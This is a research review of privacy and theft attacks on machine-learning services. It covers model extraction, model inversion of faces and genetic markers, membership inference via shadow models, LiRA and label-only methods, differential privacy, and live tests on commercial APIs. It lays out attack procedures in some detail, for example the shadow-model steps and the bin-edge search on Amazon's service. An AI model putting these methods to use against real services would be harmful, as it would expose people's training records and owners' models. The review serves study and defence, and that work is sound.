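### Models that store their training data

Kernel logistic regression works like the softmax models that attackers copy by solving equations, but it replaces each label's weighted sum of features with a weighted sum of similarities:

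zᵢ = Σᵣ αᵢᵣ K(x, xᵣ) + βᵢ

Here K(x, xᵣ) measures how similar the input x is to xᵣ, αᵢᵣ is a weight and βᵢ is a constant. The xᵣ, called representers, are training records, and the attacker solves for them along with the other unknowns.

Tramèr and colleagues tried to recover training images from a model of handwritten digits that used 20 training digits as its representers. Each digit has 64 pixels, which makes 1,280 pixel values, and the weights and constants bring the total to 1,490 unknowns. The attackers solved 50,000 equations, which took 5,000 queries because each answer contains ten scores. They started the search from random noise and ended with images that clearly resembled the training digits. The evidence is a side-by-side picture of five of the 20 digits, so it shows that records leak but not how many.

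The attacker in this test knew the number of representers. Guessing too high does little harm, because the extra representers can have a weight of zero. To test a guess that was too low, Tramèr and colleagues attacked a second model, which stored all 1,257 of its training digits, but they solved for only ten representers. Each of the ten recovered images looked like the average of the training digits in one class rather than any single digit.

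Most models do not store training records. A softmax model of the same digits has 650 parameters regardless of how many images its owner used, while the 1,257 training images contain 80,448 pixel values. Many different training sets would produce the same 650 parameters, so recovering the parameters exactly does not reveal the images. No cloud provider in 2016 offered kernel logistic regression, which does store training examples. Kernel support vector machines also store them, but attackers copy these models by retraining on their own queries, so the copy contains the attackers' examples. Services can still reveal summaries of the data, as Amazon's did with the quantiles of numerical features.

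### Model inversion

Model inversion works on models that don't store their training records. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes an earlier version of the attack that guesses one missing fact about a patient. The target model suggested a starting dose of the drug warfarin from a patient's demographic details, medical history and genetic markers. The attacker knows the patient's actual dose and every input except one genetic marker. For each possible value of that marker, the attacker runs the model, estimates how likely the actual dose would be given the model's suggestion, and multiplies that likelihood by how common the value is. The attacker then guesses the value with the highest product.

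The same method did badly on decision trees that BigML users had trained on lifestyle surveys. An attacker using it would have wrongly concluded almost 60 per cent of the time that a survey respondent had watched pornography in the past year. Fredrikson and colleagues then developed an attack that used the number of training records on each path of the tree, which BigML published for trees that anyone could download. The new attack produced no false positives for people in the training data of two trees, but it was much less precise for everyone else.

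A model can reveal facts about people whose records it never used. If a training set shows that a visible trait goes with a genetic condition, anyone can apply the finding to a stranger. *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* points out that no useful model can avoid this. Training data leaks only when an attacker learns more about people in the training set than the model reveals about everybody.

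A face image has too many unknown values for an attacker to try them all. The attacker instead picks a person's name and repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the model's confidence that it shows that person. Fredrikson and colleagues asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick the right person from a line-up using only the recovered image. For a softmax model, the workers were right more than 80 per cent of the time on average, and skilled workers close to 95 per cent. Workers did worse on images from two small neural networks, but still far better than chance.

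Each step of a reconstruction requires knowing how every pixel affects the score. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate this, and some reconstructions done this way took 1.4 seconds. With only query access, the attacker has to estimate it from altered images, as in data-free extraction. On a model of 40 people's faces, this took about 20,600 queries per face, or two for each of the 10,304 pixels. Reconstructing all 40 faces would take more than 800,000 queries, or about 16 hours at 70 milliseconds per query.

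Tramèr and colleagues first extracted a copy of the face model by solving equations, then inverted the copy on their own computer. The copy's probabilities differed from the target's by about a thousandth, and the faces looked the same as those recovered from the target itself. Extraction took 41,216 queries, a twentieth of the number needed to invert the target directly.

The paper gives 41,216 as both the number of equations and the number of queries. The figure must refer to queries, because only that reading fits the 20-fold saving and the estimate that the online part would take under an hour. Also, 41,216 is not a multiple of 40, the number of scores in each answer. But 41,216 queries would yield about 1.6 million equations for 412,160 unknowns, which contradicts the paper's description of the system as under-determined. If the researchers solved only 41,216 equations, they needed only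 about 1,030 queries, and the saving would be closer to 800-fold.

Copying the model first saves queries if the attacker wants to recover more than two faces, because direct inversion takes half as many queries per face as copying the model. Direct inversion is also adaptive, with later queries depending on earlier answers, whereas the queries used to copy the model can be sent in one batch. The attacker can then run the adaptive search on the copy, without querying the service and out of the provider's sight.

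A softmax face model is an easy target because it has no hidden layers. *The Secret Revealer* describes earlier attempts to invert neural networks, even simple ones, as unconvincing, though Fredrikson and colleagues judged their own results less harshly. It reports that inversion with a generative model has high success rates on deep networks. A generator that can draw realistic faces will do so even if the target model leaks nothing, so such an attack should be judged by whether the face belongs to the right person.

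### Membership inference with scores

Membership inference asks for less than inversion, only whether a given record was in the training set. Shokri and colleagues, in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models*, built their attack on the fact that classifiers often answer differently on records from their training set, typically with more confidence. How much more depends on the model, so the attacker needs examples. The attack goes as follows:

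1. The attacker gathers records similar to the target's training data and divides them into sets.
2. With each set, the attacker trains a shadow model, an imitation of the target whose training records the attacker knows. If the target runs on a cloud service, the attacker can use the same service.
3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and marks the answers "in" or "out".
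4. The attacker trains a second classifier to tell "in" answers from "out" answers, with a separate version for each label.
5. The attacker sends the record in question to the target and runs the answer through this classifier.

The last step is the only one that touches the target, so testing a record takes one query.

Shokri and colleagues tested an attack that flags records as members of a model's training set. They used Amazon's machine-learning service and Google's Prediction API to train models that sorted shoppers into 100 types. The training set held 10,000 shoppers' records, each with 600 yes-or-no entries for products bought. Half the records tested were members, so random guessing would give a precision (the share of flagged records that were members) of 50 per cent. The attack's median precision across the 100 types was 94 per cent for Google's model and 74 per cent for Amazon's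 with default settings, and it caught nearly all the members. On a Google model trained on Texas hospital stays, precision was above 70 per cent for half of the 100 medical procedures that the model predicted.

The attack worked best on overfitted models, which do much better on their training records than on new ones. Changing the number of shopper types in the Google models shows the pattern:

| Types of shopper | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Attack's precision |
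|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 59.0% |
| 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |

The attack also did no better than guessing on a census model that was nearly as accurate on new records as on its training records. But overfitting does not fully explain the attack's success. With a longer training run, Amazon's model had a wider accuracy gap between training records and new ones than Google's did, yet the attack's precision was 84 per cent on Amazon's model and 94 per cent on Google's.

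An attacker who has no records similar to the training data can generate some by querying the target model. The attacker starts with a random record, changes up to 128 of its 600 entries at a time, and keeps each change that raises the model's confidence that the record belongs to a chosen type of shopper. Each finished record took 156 queries on average, so the 30,000 used in the experiment took about 4.7 million. Overall precision was still 90 per cent, but the attack now identified only 53 per cent of training records, and it failed on types of shopper that were rare in the training data. Generating records is the only part of the attack that uses adaptive queries, and an attacker with suitable data can skip it. Drawing synthetic records from statistics on how often people buy each product needed no extra queries and gave 80 per cent precision.

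### Membership inference with labels only

A service that returns only labels hides the confidence that this attack relies on. An attacker can still flag every record that the model labels correctly. On a balanced test, this simple attack, known as the gap attack, is right with probability

½ + (accuracy on training records − accuracy on new records) ÷ 2

To do better, the attacker has to recover something like the missing confidence score. For logistic regression, the attacker can do this exactly, because an input's distance to the decision boundary is ln(p/(1 − p)) divided by the length of the weight vector, where p is the score. With weights (2, −1) and a constant of 0.5, the input (1, 0) has a score of 0.9241 and lies 2.5/√5, or about 1.12, from the boundary. The same formula applies to every input, so ranking records by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence.

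In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) used a record's distance from a neural network's decision boundary to infer whether the record was in the training data. The attacker uses a line search to find the boundary between the record and an input with a different label, then follows the boundary to the point nearest the record, choosing each query based on earlier answers. If the distance exceeds a threshold tuned on shadow models, the attacker classifies the record as part of the training data. Li and Zhang (2020) developed a similar attack in *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* and also found that training records lie farther from the boundary than other records.

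For data other than images, Choquette-Choo and colleagues used a cruder measure. They added random noise to the record 10,000 times and counted how often the label survived. The table shows how often each attack was right when half the records were members:

| Data set | Gap attack | Attack with scores | Label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 83.5% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| Purchases | 67.1% | 86.1% | 87.4% |
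| Hospital stays | 73.9% | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Locations visited | 72.1% | 92.6% | 89.2% |
| Census | 58.7% | 59.9% | 58.7% |

Choquette-Choo and colleagues copied the set-up of the 2016 experiments, including the small training sets, so most of the target models were heavily overfitted. The differences between the columns are therefore more reliable than the absolute values. Withholding scores barely reduced what an attacker could learn, but it raised the number of queries needed. On CIFAR-10 images, the distance attack needed about 2,500 queries per record to match the attack that uses scores, which needs only one query. With fewer than 300 queries, adding noise worked better than measuring the distance, and with fewer than 100, the label-only attacks still beat the gap attack by four points.

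The distance estimate can be wrong because it depends on where the search starts. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the usual search missed the nearest point on the boundary for more than half of the records. Its method first looks for the boundary with every other label, then continues with the closest one. *OSLO* (2024), short for one-shot label-only, aims to replace the long search with a single query. It also notes that earlier label-only attacks rarely identified members without many false alarms, a problem that the percentages in the table cannot show.

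### Why average success misleads

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that researchers had been wrong to measure attacks by their average success. It compares two attackers who try to tell whether a person's data was used in training. One is certain about a particular 0.1 per cent of people and guesses about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time about anybody. Both have the same average success, but only the first can expose anyone.

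They then examined a common attack that guesses a record was in the training set when the model's confidence in the correct label is high. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92 per cent accuracy, the attack was right 60 per cent of the time. Among the 1 per cent of images with the highest confidence, it was right only 48 per cent of the time, because easy images get high confidence whether or not they were in the training set. The attack's overall accuracy came from images with very low confidence, which were almost certainly not in the set.

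Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1 per cent. The detection rate is the share of members (records in the training data) that the attack correctly flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of non-members that it flags by mistake. The two rates are equal for an attack that guesses at random.

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) accounts for how hard a record is to classify when judging whether the target model was trained on it. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without, and converts each one's confidence p in the correct label to ln(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the record and another to the rest. The attacker then queries the target, converts its confidence in the same way, and divides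 the height of the first curve at that value by the height of the second. A high ratio is evidence that the target was trained on the record.

Suppose the target gives two images a confidence of 0.99, or about 4.6 on the logit scale. The first is a plain photograph of a ship. Shadow models trained without it average 4.5 and those trained with it average 5, so with a spread of 1.5 the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the attacker learns almost nothing. The second is an unusual photograph for which the averages are 0 and 4.5. With the same spread, its ratio is about 110, which is strong evidence that the target was trained on it. A single confidence threshold would treat the two images alike. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) finds that setting the threshold separately for each record greatly improves the attacks.

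Carlini and colleagues reran older attacks beside their own, with 256 shadow models each where the attack used them:

| Attack | CIFAR-10: right on average | CIFAR-10: detections at 0.1% false alarms | CIFAR-100: right on average | CIFAR-100: detections at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off on confidence | 59.4% | 0.0% | 78.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, as in 2016 | 59.6% | 0.3% | 74.5% | 1.6% |
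| Unusual records only | 53.5% | 2.2% | 54.5% | 4.7% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 82.6% | 27.6% |

The attack on unusual records has the weakest average result but makes more detections than the first two attacks, because it makes no confident predictions about ordinary images.

Almost all of LiRA's computation goes into training shadow models. It can improve its results by also querying shifted and mirrored versions of an image, but the attacker picks these in advance. Another attack queried each image 100 times with random noise and gained nothing at low false-alarm rates. A cap on queries would therefore do little to stop an attacker who can see the model's scores and wants to test a few records. It would hamper the label-only attacks more.

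### Models that are not overfitted

LiRA is still the standard membership inference attack. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) calls it the state of the art when the attacker has enough shadow models. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, report that newer attacks do better with few shadow models but do not beat LiRA once the attacker has more than 128.

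They then asked how well it works on models trained with more care. They trained one set of image classifiers as in the 2021 experiments, a second with stronger measures against overfitting, such as more varied alterations of the training images, and a third that also started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with 256 shadow models, the results were:

| How the target was trained | Accuracy on new images | Detections at 0.1% false alarms | Detections at 0.001% false alarms |
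|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2021 | 93.6% | 10.3% | 3.96% |
| Stronger measures against overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.25% |
| The same, with pretraining | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.07% |

The more accurate models leaked less. The table slightly overstates the drop, because a variant of LiRA that assumes the same spread for every record detected more members on the improved models, 3.5 and 0.8 per cent at a 0.1 per cent false-positive rate. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer examples of each label, detections reached 2.4 per cent even on the pretrained model.

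These rates are hard to interpret without knowing how many candidates are members. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 patients were in a training set. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the attacker would wrongly flag 99 people. Against the first model in the table, the attacker would also flag 103 members, so about half of the people flagged would be members. Against the third, the attacker would flag five members along with the same 99 non-members.

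A stricter threshold raises the share of flagged records that are members, but an attacker cannot set it precisely. The attacker does not know which records the target was trained on, so has to choose the threshold using shadow models, and it may not carry over to the target. When Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues aimed for 0.001 per cent false alarms on the second CIFAR-10 model, the average rate was 0.033 per cent. Precision was then 91 per cent if a tenth of the candidates were members and 67 per cent if a hundredth were. The list of flagged records also changed considerably when they repeated the whole procedure.

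In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) call the threat weak under realistic conditions. They checked 13 well-known attacks, in 61 combinations of attack and data set, against four conditions: the target is not overfitted, its accuracy is within 5 per cent of the best known, the attack's precision reaches 95 per cent when a tenth of the candidates are members, and the attack needs a practical amount of computation. No attack met all four, and only 16 of the 61 combinations met the precision condition. LiRA met it on most of its data sets, but they judged that its 32 to 256 shadow models require too much computation for most attackers.

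An attack that fails these conditions may still work in practice. Many combinations fell short because the researchers had attacked a poor model, and nobody knows how the attack would do on a better one. Some real models don't meet the conditions either. The shopper model that Google's service trained in 2016 got 99.9 per cent of its training records right but only 65.6 per cent of new ones, and the service gave customers no settings to change. Whether an attack meets the condition on computing time also depends on the target. Carlini and colleagues could train a CIFAR-10 model in six minutes, so training 256 of them takes about a day on one machine, but training that many models on a million images each would take much longer.

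Jebreel and colleagues also argue, more generally, that if a training set covers a whole population, everybody already knows who is in it. If it covers only part, they argue, the matching record may belong to someone else with the same details, so the person can plausibly deny being in it. This works well for short records, such as age, sex and postcode, but less well for a photograph or a hospital record with thousands of entries, which probably fits only one person. When everyone in the training set has the same disease, membership itself reveals a person's diagnosis. The review's case is strongest for ordinary members of large, varied data sets and weaker for people with unusual records, whom the likelihood-ratio attack identifies best.

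Measures against overfitting can also increase leakage. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on 2,500 images and on versions of them shifted by up to five pixels. Adding the shifted versions raised accuracy on new images from 49.7 to 58.7 per cent and weakened the attack that uses scores. But an attacker who queried the shifted versions did better than the score attack had done on the model trained without them, because the target had learned those versions too. The set-up was extreme, since the model trained on every shifted version in every round, so the effect is probably smaller in ordinary training. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues also gave their attacker shifted images, but found that stronger measures reduced leakage.

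### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits leakage by design instead of relying on a model to generalise well. It applies to a training method that involves some randomness. Take two data sets, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. The method T is differentially private with parameter ε if, for every set S of possible models,

Pr[T(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[T(D′) is in S]

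With a small ε, the owner is almost as likely to end up with any given model whether or not the person took part. Let S be the set of models whose answers would lead an attacker to flag that person. The left side is then the detection rate and the right side contains the false-alarm rate, so

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate

For ε = 1, an attacker with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent can detect at most 0.27 per cent of members. If a tenth of the candidates are members, at most 23 per cent of those the attacker labels as members can actually be members. The limit holds for any attack, including future ones. It also holds for any number and choice of queries, because every answer comes from the same finished model. For the same reason, it applies to a copy that the attacker builds from the answers and then inverts offline.

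The usual way to train a neural network with differential privacy is to cap each record's influence on every training step and add random noise. Most such methods satisfy a slightly looser version of the definition, which adds a tiny constant to the right-hand side. The noise lowers accuracy. When Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned private CIFAR-10 models to be about as accurate as ordinary ones, ε exceeded 100, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. Starting from a pretrained network helped a great deal and gave them the best balance of privacy and accuracy. In a critical review, Jebreel and colleagues object that even a 1 per cent loss of accuracy can matter in medicine, and they doubt that the loss is worth accepting to prevent an attack they consider weak.

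Differential privacy with parameter ε limits what a model reveals about any single record. If the owner counts each photograph as a separate record, someone with ten photographs in a face recogniser's training data has only the weaker guarantee of 10ε. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts the model has learned about a whole population, so a differentially private warfarin model could still help someone guess a patient's genetic marker.

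Differential privacy does not prevent a model from being copied. For example, a logistic regression whose owner sets every weight and the constant to zero without looking at any data is perfectly private, with ε = 0, because no record influenced it. It gives every input a score of 0.5, so anyone can copy it after a few queries. A useful private model is no harder to copy. Its weights contain noise, but training adds the noise only once, and the service answers every query with the same weights. With d features, an attacker can recover those weights, noise included, from d + 1 exact scores.

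## Tests against commercial services

A target model on a researcher's own machine takes inputs in a known format and never changes. A commercial service may transform inputs before its model receives them, return coarse scores, limit daily use and switch to a new model without notice. Live tests show which laboratory attacks still work under these conditions. But researchers usually can't inspect the provider's model, so they can judge a copy of it only by comparing its answers with the service's or by measuring its accuracy.

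### Amazon and BigML in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues trained a decision tree at BigML on the records of 1,000 loan applicants, set it up as a model that customers could query but not download, and attacked it from a second account. BigML's public gallery listed the number of features and their types and ranges. Path finding took 1,722 queries and 17 minutes with complete inputs, while the version that leaves features blank took 1,150 queries and under 11 minutes. Both copies reproduced every path in the tree, although two of its 26 leaves returned the same label and score. Nearly all the time was spent waiting for BigML, which took about half a second to answer each query.

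Amazon used logistic regression for classification, and an attacker can normally copy a logistic regression model by solving equations. By default, however, Amazon sorted each numeric feature's training values into bins that held equal numbers of records, and gave each bin its own weight. A person's income, for example, affected the score only through the bin it fell into. An attacker who doesn't know where the bins begin and end can't write down the equations.

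The attacker can find the bin edges by varying one feature and keeping the others fixed. The score stays constant within a bin and jumps when the input crosses an edge, so a binary search can locate each edge, here to within 0.001. Amazon's treatment of blank features then made the equations easy to solve. A blank feature added nothing to the total, so an empty input revealed the model's constant, and an input with only the income filled in revealed the constant plus the weight of one income bin.

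| Data set | Default binning | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial points) | Yes | 278 | 28 |
| Iris (flowers) | Yes | 644 | 68 |
| Handwritten digits | No | 650 | 70 |
| Adult (census) | Yes | 1,485 | 149 |

All four copies gave the same label as their targets on every input tested. The researchers switched binning off for the digits model, and copying it took one query per parameter, as in the laboratory. Copying the iris model took nearly as many queries, although it has only four features, largely because the attacker had to search for the bin edges.

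The bin edges also reveal quantiles of the training data. If a service uses ten bins for income, the lowest edge is the income below which a tenth of the people in the training data fall, and the middle edge is their median income. This leak doesn't depend on overfitting, and anyone who copies the model also learns these values.

Amazon's documentation did not explain how the service handled missing inputs or mention that it turned categories into yes-or-no features. Tramèr and colleagues guessed at these details, tried to extract the model under each guess, and kept the guesses that produced matching copies.

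The researchers owned the models they attacked, so the BigML test only simulated theft from another customer. The Amazon test was closer to a real case, because any customer could extract a model from its own account to avoid prediction fees. The models in both tests were small and trained on public data.

### A text classifier with a daily limit

DatumBox built its subjectivity classifier itself and allowed 1,000 free calls a day. Shi and colleagues copied the classifier without knowing its training data or model type. They grouped tweets by which of the two labels DatumBox gave them, measured how often the copy disagreed in each group, and reported the higher rate. A copy that gave every tweet the more common label would therefore score badly.

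With 1,107 training tweets, the worse rate was 19.23 per cent for active learning and 31.08 per cent for random choice, against 12.88 per cent for the copy trained on 5,000 random tweets. The first two figures come from the small test set of 100 tweets, and the published percentages fit only one split, 74 tweets that DatumBox called subjective and 26 that it called objective. Turning the percentages back into tweets gives the following counts of disagreements:

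| Extra training tweets | Active learning: subjective (of 74) | Objective (of 26) | Total | Random choice: subjective (of 74) | Objective (of 26) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 8 | 33 | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| 224 | 21 | 7 | 28 | 23 | 8 | 31 |
| 579 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 22 | 8 | 30 |
| 1,007 | 14 | 5 | 19 | 23 | 8 | 31 |

The 19.23 per cent disagreement rate is five tweets out of 26, and a sixth disagreement would have raised it to 23.08 per cent. The comparison with random choice rests on a difference of 12 tweets. Shi and colleagues do not report how many tweets both copies classified differently from DatumBox. If there were none, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in eight even if neither method were better. If most of the disagreements were on the same tweets, chance would be a much less likely explanation.

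Results with active learning improved steadily as the number of tweets grew, which counts in its favour. But the selection rule discarded only the half of the new tweets on which the copy was most confident, and it would be surprising if this alone added 12 points. The researchers also appear to have tuned the network's settings and cut-off on the same 100 test tweets, which would make all these copies look better than they were.

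The counts also make it more likely that the random learner was badly tuned. After 1,107 tweets, it disagreed with DatumBox on 31 test tweets, while a program that labeled every tweet subjective would have disagreed on 26. That program would fail the researchers' measure, but the comparison shows how little the random learner had learned.

In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Black-Box API Attacks with Limited Training Data*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2019) attacked DatumBox again, with a larger test set of 500 tweets. A copy trained on 100 random tweets disagreed with the service on 45 per cent of the test set. They then trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network invents examples and another tries to tell them from real ones. Adding 100 invented tweets with invented labels to the training set cut the disagreement to 27.4 per cent without another call to the service.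 Adding 300 was worse, at 31.8 per cent. Training on 3,000 real tweets gave 25.8 per cent.

Invented tweets can't add information about DatumBox beyond what the 100 real labels contained, so the improvement must have come from training the copy better. Testing several amounts of invented data and highlighting the best result may have added a little to the reported improvement. Better training may also explain part of the 2018 improvement. The results also depend heavily on how the researchers set up the copy, since a copy trained on 3,000 random tweets in 2019 disagreed with DatumBox twice as often as one trained on 5,000 in 2018.

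The daily limit slowed these attacks but did not stop them. Labeling the tweets for the 2018 active-learning copy, including its test tweets, took 1,207 calls over two days. Labeling 5,000 randomly chosen training tweets took five days and produced a better copy.

### Image classifiers and altered pictures

In *CloudLeak* (2020), Yu, Yang and colleagues attacked image classifiers at five companies. They trained the Microsoft, Google and IBM classifiers themselves, using public pictures of traffic signs, flowers and faces. They also attacked Clarifai's own model for detecting offensive images and Face++'s own model for recognising emotions in faces.

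Their attack invents its queries by altering real pictures. The attacker starts with a network already trained on a large public image collection. For each picture, a method called FeatureFool takes a second picture with a different label and makes small changes to the first until the copy's internal representation of it moves towards that of the second. The altered picture then lies near the copy's decision boundary. The attacker sends it to the service, retrains the last few layers of the copy on the answer and repeats the process with new pictures. The table compares this with sending unaltered pictures chosen at random:

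| Service and task | Target's accuracy | Queries | Copy's accuracy, random pictures | Copy's accuracy, FeatureFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 77.93% | 1,290 | 45.30% | 66.91% |
| | | 2,150 | 70.03% | 76.05% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 90.69% | 1,530 | 64.02% | 72.35% |
| | | 2,550 | 79.22% | 88.14% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 92.10% | 1,000 | 72.30% | 87.10% |
| | | 1,500 | 76.10% | 91.60% |
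| Face++, emotions | 72.10% | 1,360 | 43.14% | 65.33% |
| | | 2,000 | 58.10% | 70.76% |
| Google, flowers | 89.22% | 2,550 | 60.10% | 88.14% |

On IBM's service, a copy of an 83-person face recogniser reached 83.73 per cent accuracy after 3,320 queries, compared with 84.94 per cent for the target model. Yu and colleagues also tried an older attack by Tramèr and colleagues on the traffic-sign model. The resulting copy was only about 16 per cent accurate after 2,150 queries, probably because the attack's line searches produce many nearly identical pictures.

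These figures are accuracies, so they don't show fidelity, which is how often a copy gives the same answer as its target. The best Face++ copy and its target could have agreed on anywhere from 43 to 99 per cent of the test pictures.

The advantage of altered pictures reached 22 points in the middle of the query budget but was much smaller for traffic signs at the end. The random-picture baseline is unsteady, however. Random pictures gave 79.22 per cent accuracy against Microsoft's flower model and 60.10 per cent against Google's, although both models had learned from the same flower pictures and the attacker sent the same number of queries. The FeatureFool copies of the two models scored exactly the same. If random pictures had worked as well against Google's model as against Microsoft's, altering pictures would have added about nine points instead of 28.

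Live attacks also went beyond classifiers in 2020, when Wallace and colleagues attacked commercial machine-translation systems, as *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) recounts.

In 2021, Gong and colleagues tested InverseNet on Alibaba Cloud's pornography detector, which sorted pictures into "porn", "sexy" and "normal". The documentation described neither the training data nor the model's architecture. The attackers used only the returned label and drew their queries from 135,325 internet pictures in five categories, three of them related to pornography. Their copy agreed with the service on 76.87 per cent of test pictures after 1,000 queries and on 80.53 per cent after 5,000.

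Sending five times as many queries removed only about a sixth of the disagreements between the copy and the service. Gong and colleagues give no result for randomly chosen pictures on this service, so the test doesn't show how much their selection and reconstruction methods contributed. Because there are only three labels, a copy can also agree with the service fairly often without learning much. If 60 per cent of the test pictures were "normal", a copy that always gave that label would score at least close to 60 per cent.

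### Four providers compared

Liang, Li and Pang (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks Revisited*, working with Ting Wang, ran the broadest of these tests, on services from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Face++. The services recognised emotions in faces or judged the sentiment of a text. In the basic attack, the attacker sent four-fifths of a public data set to the service, trained a copy on the returned scores and measured fidelity on the remaining fifth. This amounted to about 27,000 queries for EXPW, the largest set of faces, 12,000 for RAFDB and 3,000 for FER+. The table gives fidelity for the three providers that returned exact scores for every label:

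| Data set | Amazon | Face++ | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDEF (posed faces) | 77.78% | 73.61% | not tested |
| RAFDB (faces) | 63.53% | 66.76% | 85.01% |
| EXPW (faces) | 71.09% | 68.40% | 84.31% |
| FER+ (faces) | 63.20% | 64.29% | 80.36% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 84.30% | not tested | 86.35% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 90.88% | not tested | 92.18% |

On RAFDB, the same attack with the same pictures scored from 63.53 per cent to about 84 per cent, depending on the provider. (The paper's text gives 83.98 per cent for Microsoft, but its table lists that figure for a copy trained on EXPW.) Amazon sorted faces into eight emotions and the others into seven, so part of the gap comes from the labels. The providers also trained on different data. A target that makes predictable decisions is easier to copy, so a high score doesn't mean that the provider's security is weak.

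A copy was useful only on inputs like those the attacker had sent. The KDEF pictures show volunteers making exaggerated faces on request, and a copy of Amazon's model trained on these pictures agreed with Amazon on only 33.64 per cent of RAFDB's more natural faces. Copies trained on the larger EXPW set worked well on other datasets. A copy of Microsoft's model trained on EXPW agreed with the service on 83.13 per cent of FER+ faces, more than the copy trained on FER+ itself.

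In Liang and colleagues' tests on text, how the attacker trained the copy mattered more than anything else they varied. The language model XLNet reached 84.50 per cent fidelity to Amazon's sentiment classifier when pretrained on a large body of text, but 36.39 per cent when it started from random weights. RoBERTa's fidelity rose from 42.93 to 81.20 per cent when the researchers replaced a basic training algorithm with a newer one. The copy's size and architecture made little difference, except that one image network from 2012 lagged well behind the rest.

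Liang and colleagues also re-created attacks on older versions of the services using HAPI, a collection of 1,761,417 queries that other researchers had sent to commercial services between 2020 and 2022, together with the answers. HAPI recorded only the highest score, so Liang and colleagues divided the remaining probability equally among the other labels. Fidelity to Microsoft's emotion model on FER+ rose by 5.93 points between 2020 and 2021, while the model became 3.03 points more accurate. Most other combinations hardly changed. Liang and colleagues concluded that the providers had updated their models but probably not added defences against extraction.

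The updates also make stolen copies less faithful to the service. Amazon's sentiment classifier gave the same label in 2020 and 2021 to only 83.2 per cent of the film reviews, so a perfect copy made in 2020 would have had a fidelity of about 83 per cent a year later. That may not matter to a thief who wants a free classifier, but a copy kept for evading a filter would need refreshing.

### Choosing queries on live services

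Liang and colleagues tested active learning with the K-center rule, which Pal and colleagues had used in ActiveThief to pick varied inputs. The attacker sent between 1,024 and 8,192 pictures in batches of 64, and chose them either at random or by the rule. The table gives the copies' fidelity:

| Queries | Microsoft, RAFDB: random | K-center | Microsoft, EXPW: random | K-center | Amazon, RAFDB: random | K-center |
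|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 76.74% | 76.45% | 75.94% | 74.56% | 53.52% | 52.14% |
| 2,048 | 79.28% | 79.17% | 78.52% | 77.09% | 57.07% | 56.03% |
| 4,096 | 81.76% | 82.02% | 79.76% | 79.42% | 59.41% | 58.81% |
| 6,144 | 82.74% | 82.93% | 81.08% | 80.43% | 61.08% | 60.32% |
| 8,192 | 83.20% | 84.00% | 81.57% | 81.04% | 61.69% | 61.81% |

K-center beat random choice in four of the 15 comparisons, by at most 0.8 points, and was half a point worse on average. It did worst with small budgets, where an attacker would most want help. Liang and colleagues advise against using active learning in real attacks.

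In Pal and colleagues' laboratory tests, the same rule, k-center, had won 28 of 30 comparisons, by about two points on average. Liang and colleagues suggest that the first copies represented faces badly because they were trained on few of them. K-center uses the copy's own representation to decide which pictures differ, so it chose poorly at first, and by the time the copy had improved, the attacker had used most of the budget. This explanation fits the losses at small budgets. Liang and colleagues normally started their copies from random weights, and k-center might have chosen better with a copy that had already been trained on faces.

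The pools of pictures also differed. Pal and colleagues attacked traffic-sign and object classifiers with 120,000 unrelated photographs, many of which were of little use for training the copy, so choosing well could help a lot. Every picture in the live test showed a face and came from the same collection as the test pictures. A random sample from such a pool already resembles the test set, whereas a rule that favors unusual pictures uses queries on faces that are rare in the test set. The RAFDB pool was also small. An attacker with 8,192 queries sends about two-thirds of it, so any two selection methods would pick many of the same pictures.

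Third, the live services returned a score for every emotion, while Pal and colleagues' targets returned only labels. Each answer from a live service therefore gave the attacker more information, which left less to gain from choosing queries carefully. None of the tests varied these three conditions separately, so their relative importance remains unknown.

Laboratory and live results disagree less than they first appear to. Liang and colleagues calculate that K-center's average gain in the ActiveThief tests on CIFAR-10 was only 0.976 points, and that it did worse than random choice at 25,000 queries. The DatumBox result differs more, with a gain of 12 points. That service returned only labels and may have used a simple model, so a few well-chosen labels could reveal a lot about it. But the test set was small, which makes this result the weakest evidence of the three.

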